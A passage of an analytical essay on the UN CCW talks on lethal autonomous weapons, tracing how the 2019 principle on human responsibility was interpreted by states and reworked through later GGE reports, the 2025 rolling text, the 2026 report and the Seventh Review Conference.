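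Using the term did not commit a government to new law. India, Japan and the Netherlands were among the 16, but Bruun lists all three among the states that opposed starting treaty negotiations. She writes that states broadly agreed that control is a means of complying with IHL, not an end in itself. A government could therefore support human control and still argue that whatever achieves compliance is enough.

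China (2022) took a stricter position in one respect, describing acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend "at any time". The anti-tank munitions that the GGE discussed in 2018, which nobody can recall after release, would fail this test if China counted them as autonomous. China's position was looser in another respect, because it wanted each country to choose its own measures based on its national situation. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* observes that China's standard of "appropriate" human involvement makes it considerably harder to determine who is accountable when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous.

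### Principles without policy

Human Rights Watch objected to the guiding principles before the CCW's parties endorsed them. In March 2019 its researcher Bonnie Docherty delivered the *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which complained that some of the principles merely restated international law and others made uncontroversial points. The list referred to "crafting potential policy measures" but contained none, and it did not mention a treaty as a possible goal, although most states in the room had called for one. Docherty also feared that work on the principles would take time away from discussing the proposals for what to do next.

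She criticised the word "responsibility" in principle (b). She said it meant legal responsibility in what is now principle (d), but in (b) it meant what delegations had been calling human control. The wording only partly supports her, since (d) uses the terms "accountability" and a "responsible" chain of command, and many delegations would have preferred "control" in (b) but did not get it. The confusion she described is still real. One government can claim to honour principle (b) because its courts could try a commander, while another thinks the same sentence requires the commander to control the weapon, and there is no agreed standard for judging either of them wrong.

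By May 2020, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote its commentary for 160 organisations in 66 countries, states had added principle (c), on human-machine interaction. The Campaign saw human control reflected in (c) rather than (b), but complained that (c) gave no significant guidance on how to ensure that control. It wrote that the eleven principles were "never supposed to be an end in themselves".

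It wanted a treaty with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control. The treaty would ban weapons too complex for their users to understand, and possibly all weapons that select and engage people as targets. For other weapons, it would set positive duties, such as requiring operators to understand a weapon before activating it.

Some governments agreed that the principles were insufficient. Human Rights Watch reported that Sri Lanka told the September meeting that states had never meant them to be the regulatory framework, and that Algeria called for a legal foundation for them. The NGO Article 36 was less critical in its 2019 commentary. It saw some use in affirming that accountability cannot pass to machines, though it thought people should be able to take this for granted.

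The United States also wanted to build on the principles, which it called a foundation for the GGE's future work, but it disagrees with the campaigners about what should follow from them. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020), Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said that the regulatory response depends on whether existing law can address all the serious concerns about removing human control. Governments that think existing law can address them have little reason to want more than shared good practices.

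### How well does each interpretation fit the words?

The second sentence of Principle (b) refers to the weapon's entire life cycle, and the principle mentions neither control nor any minimum human role at the moment of attack. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* reports that the GGE's 2021 Chair proposed a similar idea, writing that people can exercise responsibility "in various ways" across the life cycle. A government that relies on testing, training and a commander's order therefore does not contradict the principle.

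Brazil also argued for human control without relying on principle (b). Its roadmap for the GGE was guided by principles (c) and (d), and linked (b) only to a proposal for conferences with industry, scientists and military experts on artificial intelligence standards. Principle (b) implies a requirement of control only if people can properly answer only for what they could foresee and influence. That premise is persuasive, but it is not written in the principle.

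The American and British interpretation also adds to Principle (b) the claim that existing law and command structures are enough to keep humans responsible. The word "retained" in the principle implies that they might not be.

In the 2022 paper, the six governments proposed that nobody should design autonomous functions for attacks "that would not be the responsibility of the human command". They seem to have recognised that such attacks are possible, since the prohibition would otherwise make no sense. They also wanted developers to ensure that forces can anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as the rules on distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances. The United Kingdom similarly wanted human responsibility to rest on a clear account of how people exercise control, and called human judgement over a system's outcomes "essential". On this evidence, governments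 that defend existing law also accept that responsibility depends on some degree of foresight and control.

The two camps' recommended measures also overlap. Minor found that at least 14 of the 2020 commentaries mentioned limits on how long or where a weapon operates, and the 2022 paper includes both kinds of limit. The main difference is that the 2022 paper says measures against unintended attacks "can include" such limits, whereas Brazil and the campaigners want a treaty to make control compulsory. Minor would also start with the time, place and target that a person must control in each attack, and then choose technical devices. A self-destruct mechanism, for example, is useful because it can limit how long a weapon operates, but it is not itself a principle of control.

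Brazil and the United States could both accept an active protection system that shoots down missiles aimed at a vehicle, although no human approves each shot, but they might disagree about a munition that searches a town for several hours. Brazil would require someone to be able to supervise the attack and stop it. The US commentary describes monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms as precautions that a force "may" take, so a commander with good reason to trust the munition might lawfully launch it without either. Both countries could cite principle (b), because in each case a human would decide to use the weapon and have to answer for it.

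## What has become of the principle since 2019?

The GGE has never amended principle (b), but it has reworked the idea in several later texts. The newer wording is more specific about who is responsible. It also follows existing law more closely, which suits governments that see no need for new rules.

### The reports of 2022 and 2023

Part of the later wording dates from 2019. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists a separate conclusion from that year's report, which is that individuals, states and the parties to a conflict "remain at all times responsible" for meeting their duties under international law. The claim is modest because it makes people responsible for obeying the law, not for everything a weapon does. The Chair's summary of the 2020 talks included it again as a possible basis for consensus, but the GGE could not agree on substantive conclusions for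 2020 or 2021.

The GGE on LAWS reached consensus again in July 2022, on a very short text. In paragraph 19 of its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group recognised that every internationally wrongful act of a state "entails international responsibility of that State", including acts that might involve LAWS. It added that states and the humans responsible for planning and conducting attacks must comply with IHL.

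The sentence on wrongful acts repeats the opening rule of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles almost word for word, so it created no new law. It does cover state responsibility, which principle (b) leaves out by referring only to human responsibility. In the original version of the hypothetical bus strike, where neither the operator nor the commander committed a crime, the victims' government would rely on this rule. But the rule applies only once someone has shown that the strike was wrongful, and the GGE did not settle whether a malfunction that kills civilians is a wrongful act.

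The sentence on humans is narrower than principle (b) because it covers the people who plan and conduct attacks but not those who design, test or buy the weapons. Paragraph 19 also doesn't mention machines or accountability.

The 2023 report mostly covered what forces should do before and during an attack. Digital Watch's summary lists limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration and scope of its operations, training for operators, and a rule against deploying systems that cannot comply with international law. The summary includes no new conclusion on responsibility, but the limits help indirectly because a commander can answer for a four-hour mission more easily than for a four-week one.

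### Box V of the rolling text

In late 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE the more ambitious task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired this work from 2024 to 2026. He organised it around a rolling text, a draft in numbered boxes that he revised as the talks went on. Box V dealt with responsibility and accountability.

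The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, opens with a warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, so its wording is still a draft. The first two paragraphs of Box V closely follow principles (b) and (d), which makes the differences easy to see.

| | Guiding principles, 2019 | Box V, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Principle (b) and paragraph 1** | | |
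| Who is responsible | Humans, unspecified | "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals" |
| Main verb | "must be retained" | "remain at all times responsible and accountable" |
| Legal standard | None | "applicable international law" |
| Responsible for what | "decisions on the use of weapons systems" | "their decisions with regard to LAWS" |
| What cannot pass to machines | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
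| Life cycle | "should be considered" | "should be considered" |
| **Principle (d) and paragraph 2** | | |
| Who must ensure accountability | Unspecified | States |
| Whose accountability | Unspecified | Individuals' |
| Activities | Developing, deploying and using | Use |
| Legal standard | "applicable international law" | States' obligations under IHL |
| Chain of command | "responsible chain of human command and control" | The same phrase |

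Paragraph 1 partly answers the question of who must retain responsibility. "Parties to armed conflict" can include organised armed groups, which had no part in endorsing the guiding principles. "Decisions with regard to LAWS" is also broader than decisions on use, and would cover a procurement official's decision to hide bad test results. The word "their" makes each person or state responsible for their own decisions, much as the United States proposed in 2020. It is still unclear who is responsible for the choice of a target when no human made it.

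The change of verb matters more. Under principle (b), human responsibility "must be retained", which a government can fail to do, while in Box V people and states "remain" responsible. The new wording is more logical, because people still have responsibility if it cannot pass to a machine, but it is also harder to violate. A government that fielded a weapon its commanders did not understand would arguably breach principle (b), but it could accept paragraph 1 and argue that those commanders were as responsible as ever.

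The reference to applicable international law has a similar effect. The commander in the original bus case would be accountable only as far as existing law allows, which might not be very far. Paragraph 1 does remove an awkward step in principle (b), which derived responsibility from accountability without explaining how the two are connected. Under Box V, only people can have responsibility or accountability, but the draft defines neither term.

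The most significant new word in paragraph 2 is "individual", because Human Rights Watch had always wanted personal accountability. But the duty applies only "in accordance with their obligations under IHL", and IHL requires states to act against people who commit violations, not to hold someone responsible for every accident. Where nobody foresaw the harm, the gap that Human Rights Watch described would probably remain. Paragraph 2 also omits development, so only paragraph 1 covers engineers.

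The other three paragraphs of Box V add measures that principles (b) and (d) do not contain. States "should" provide understandable interfaces, instructions for personnel, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. They "must" take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. They also "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and to act on them. Box V thus uses "must" for duties that states largely have already. If a commander launched a munition without understanding its error rate, the state would have to investigate afterwards, but Box V only recommends the training that might have prevented the strike.

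Box III of the same draft comes close to stating the premise that principle (b) leaves out, that people can answer only for what they could foresee and influence. Under Box III, states should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects of LAWS, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It would also ban the use of LAWS if their effects cannot be "anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".

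Digital Watch reports that an earlier version of the text, dated 8 November 2024, included a prohibition on LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the text had dropped this separate prohibition and described such judgement and control as "needed" to ensure compliance with international law. Box III also referred to a "responsible chain of command and control" without the word "human", though Stop Killer Robots insisted in March 2026 that such chains must always be human.

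### The report of September 2026

In den Bosch turned the rolling text into a draft report. He circulated it on 7 July 2026 and a revised version on 3 September, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The boxes became numbered paragraphs, and the numbers changed between drafts. On 2 September, the contents of Box V were in paragraphs 43 to 47.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of that day's debate, records a dispute over the paragraph on investigations. In den Bosch had narrowed it to incidents arising from a state's own use of LAWS, but Russia still wanted to delete it. Russia argued that the paragraph interfered in states' internal affairs, that "must" amounted to dictating to them, and that the two preceding paragraphs were enough. Pakistan replied that the paragraph left states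 free to choose their own mechanisms, and that customary law already requires them to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Russia did not object in that statement to the paragraphs on responsibility and individual accountability.

Pakistan also explained why those paragraphs depend on the technical ones, which at the time included requirements that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan argued that a person can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable and consistent. To establish individual accountability afterwards, investigators must be able to trace and explain what the weapon did. In the bus case, they would need to know whether the munition misread its sensors or someone had loaded too broad a target profile.

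Russia objected that nobody had defined the four terms or shown how to apply them. It had a point about definitions, since "explainable" could mean anything from a readable log to a full account of how a neural network reached its output. But Russia had also offered to work on defining the terms, so their vagueness was a reason to clarify the requirements, not necessarily to drop them. The ICRC (2026) supported the requirements in its comments on the July draft, as part of putting the IHL ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

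Negotiators apparently dropped at least some of the safeguards. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a press report that American and Russian diplomats deleted wording on "predictable and reliable" operation during the last 15 hours of talks. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) identifies the source as *The Washington Post*, which also reported that the two countries had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence.

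The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, but its story fits what Austria had already said publicly in the week after the talks ended. Austria told other governments that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It did not name the delegations.

The GGE adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said 128 countries had agreed to it. That is every party to the CCW, though consensus means only that no party blocked the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

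The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting for the CCW's next review conference. He said that the adopted elements included measures on responsibility and accountability, but he did not go through their wording. The December 2025 wording therefore shows what states were working from, and the adopted wording may differ. He also described a requirement that people be able to understand how LAWS are used and what effects to expect, so some of the link between foresight and responsibility remained after the final night.

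### What "must" means

The choice of verbs caused trouble throughout the week because the CCW's parties have different treaty obligations. Russia disliked "it is prohibited" in one paragraph and proposed "must not", but In den Bosch answered that others might object to "must". Türkiye and the United States, for example, have not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains rules on weapons reviews and commanders' duties. At the request of several states, In den Bosch had aligned the paragraph on legal reviews with the exact wording of the Protocol's article 36.

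Türkiye addressed the problem shortly before the adoption, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed by machine. It was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that "must" reflects only the obligations that already bind each state. It did not accept that the paragraphs reflected customary law, which would bind states whatever treaties they had joined. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon. In den Bosch agreed to put the statement on the record.

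Türkiye listed several paragraphs, including 41 and 42, as examples. The paragraph on legal reviews had moved from 39 to 37 since 2 September. If the later paragraphs also moved by two places, 41 and 42 are the ones on responsibility and individual accountability. On Türkiye's reading, the duty to ensure individual accountability would then add nothing to each state's existing obligations. A government outside Additional Protocol I could accept the sentence and still deny that the Protocol's rules on commanders apply to it.

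One state's statement does not change the text for the others, and a government that has joined the Protocol could not use such a statement to escape its own duties. But Türkiye's reading fits the status of the report. The report is not a treaty, and the GGE forwarded it "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same wording that introduced the guiding principles. Other states could hardly claim that the word "must" alone had created an obligation.

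Türkiye and In den Bosch both referred to "control and human judgement", whereas the December draft had "human judgement and control". If the adopted text puts "control" first, "human" will clearly describe only the judgement and no longer the control. The United States sought much the same distinction in 2019.

The report also has a narrower scope than principle (b), which applies to all weapons systems. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis by Aurel Sari, quotes paragraph 25, under which a system counts as a LAWS if it can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening. Sari notes that this could cover parts of a network, such as a sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon. A very large group of people could then be making decisions "with regard to LAWS".

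Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded an understanding of paragraph 25 that distinguishes a particular group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as one enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon selects what to hit. Setting only the class does not take a weapon outside the characterisation. The munition in the bus case would therefore count as a LAWS even though a commander had approved the type of target. The GGE thus recognised that a human may decide to use a weapon without deciding what it strikes, which the wording of principle (b) had left unclear.

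### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the review conference, where the CCW's parties review the treaty every few years, consider and endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Governments had already set out their positions at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of deliberation would resolve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important for compliance with IHL but wanted each state to choose its forms. The United States also opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law suffices, as ThePrint had reported in March.

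Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise on timing. His draft mandate of 23 October provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries from different regions had wanted the draft protocol a year earlier. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

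The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to end on Friday 20 November, but ran into Saturday morning. The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that is openly critical of the outcome and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages, and by about 2:00 a.m. were prepared to negotiate an "instrument" and decide later whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference had been deleted.

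The parties instructed the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), drafting will continue until 2028, and the group is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Because the GGE decides by consensus, Russia, the United States or any other party could block a recommendation to turn the elements on responsibility into treaty law.
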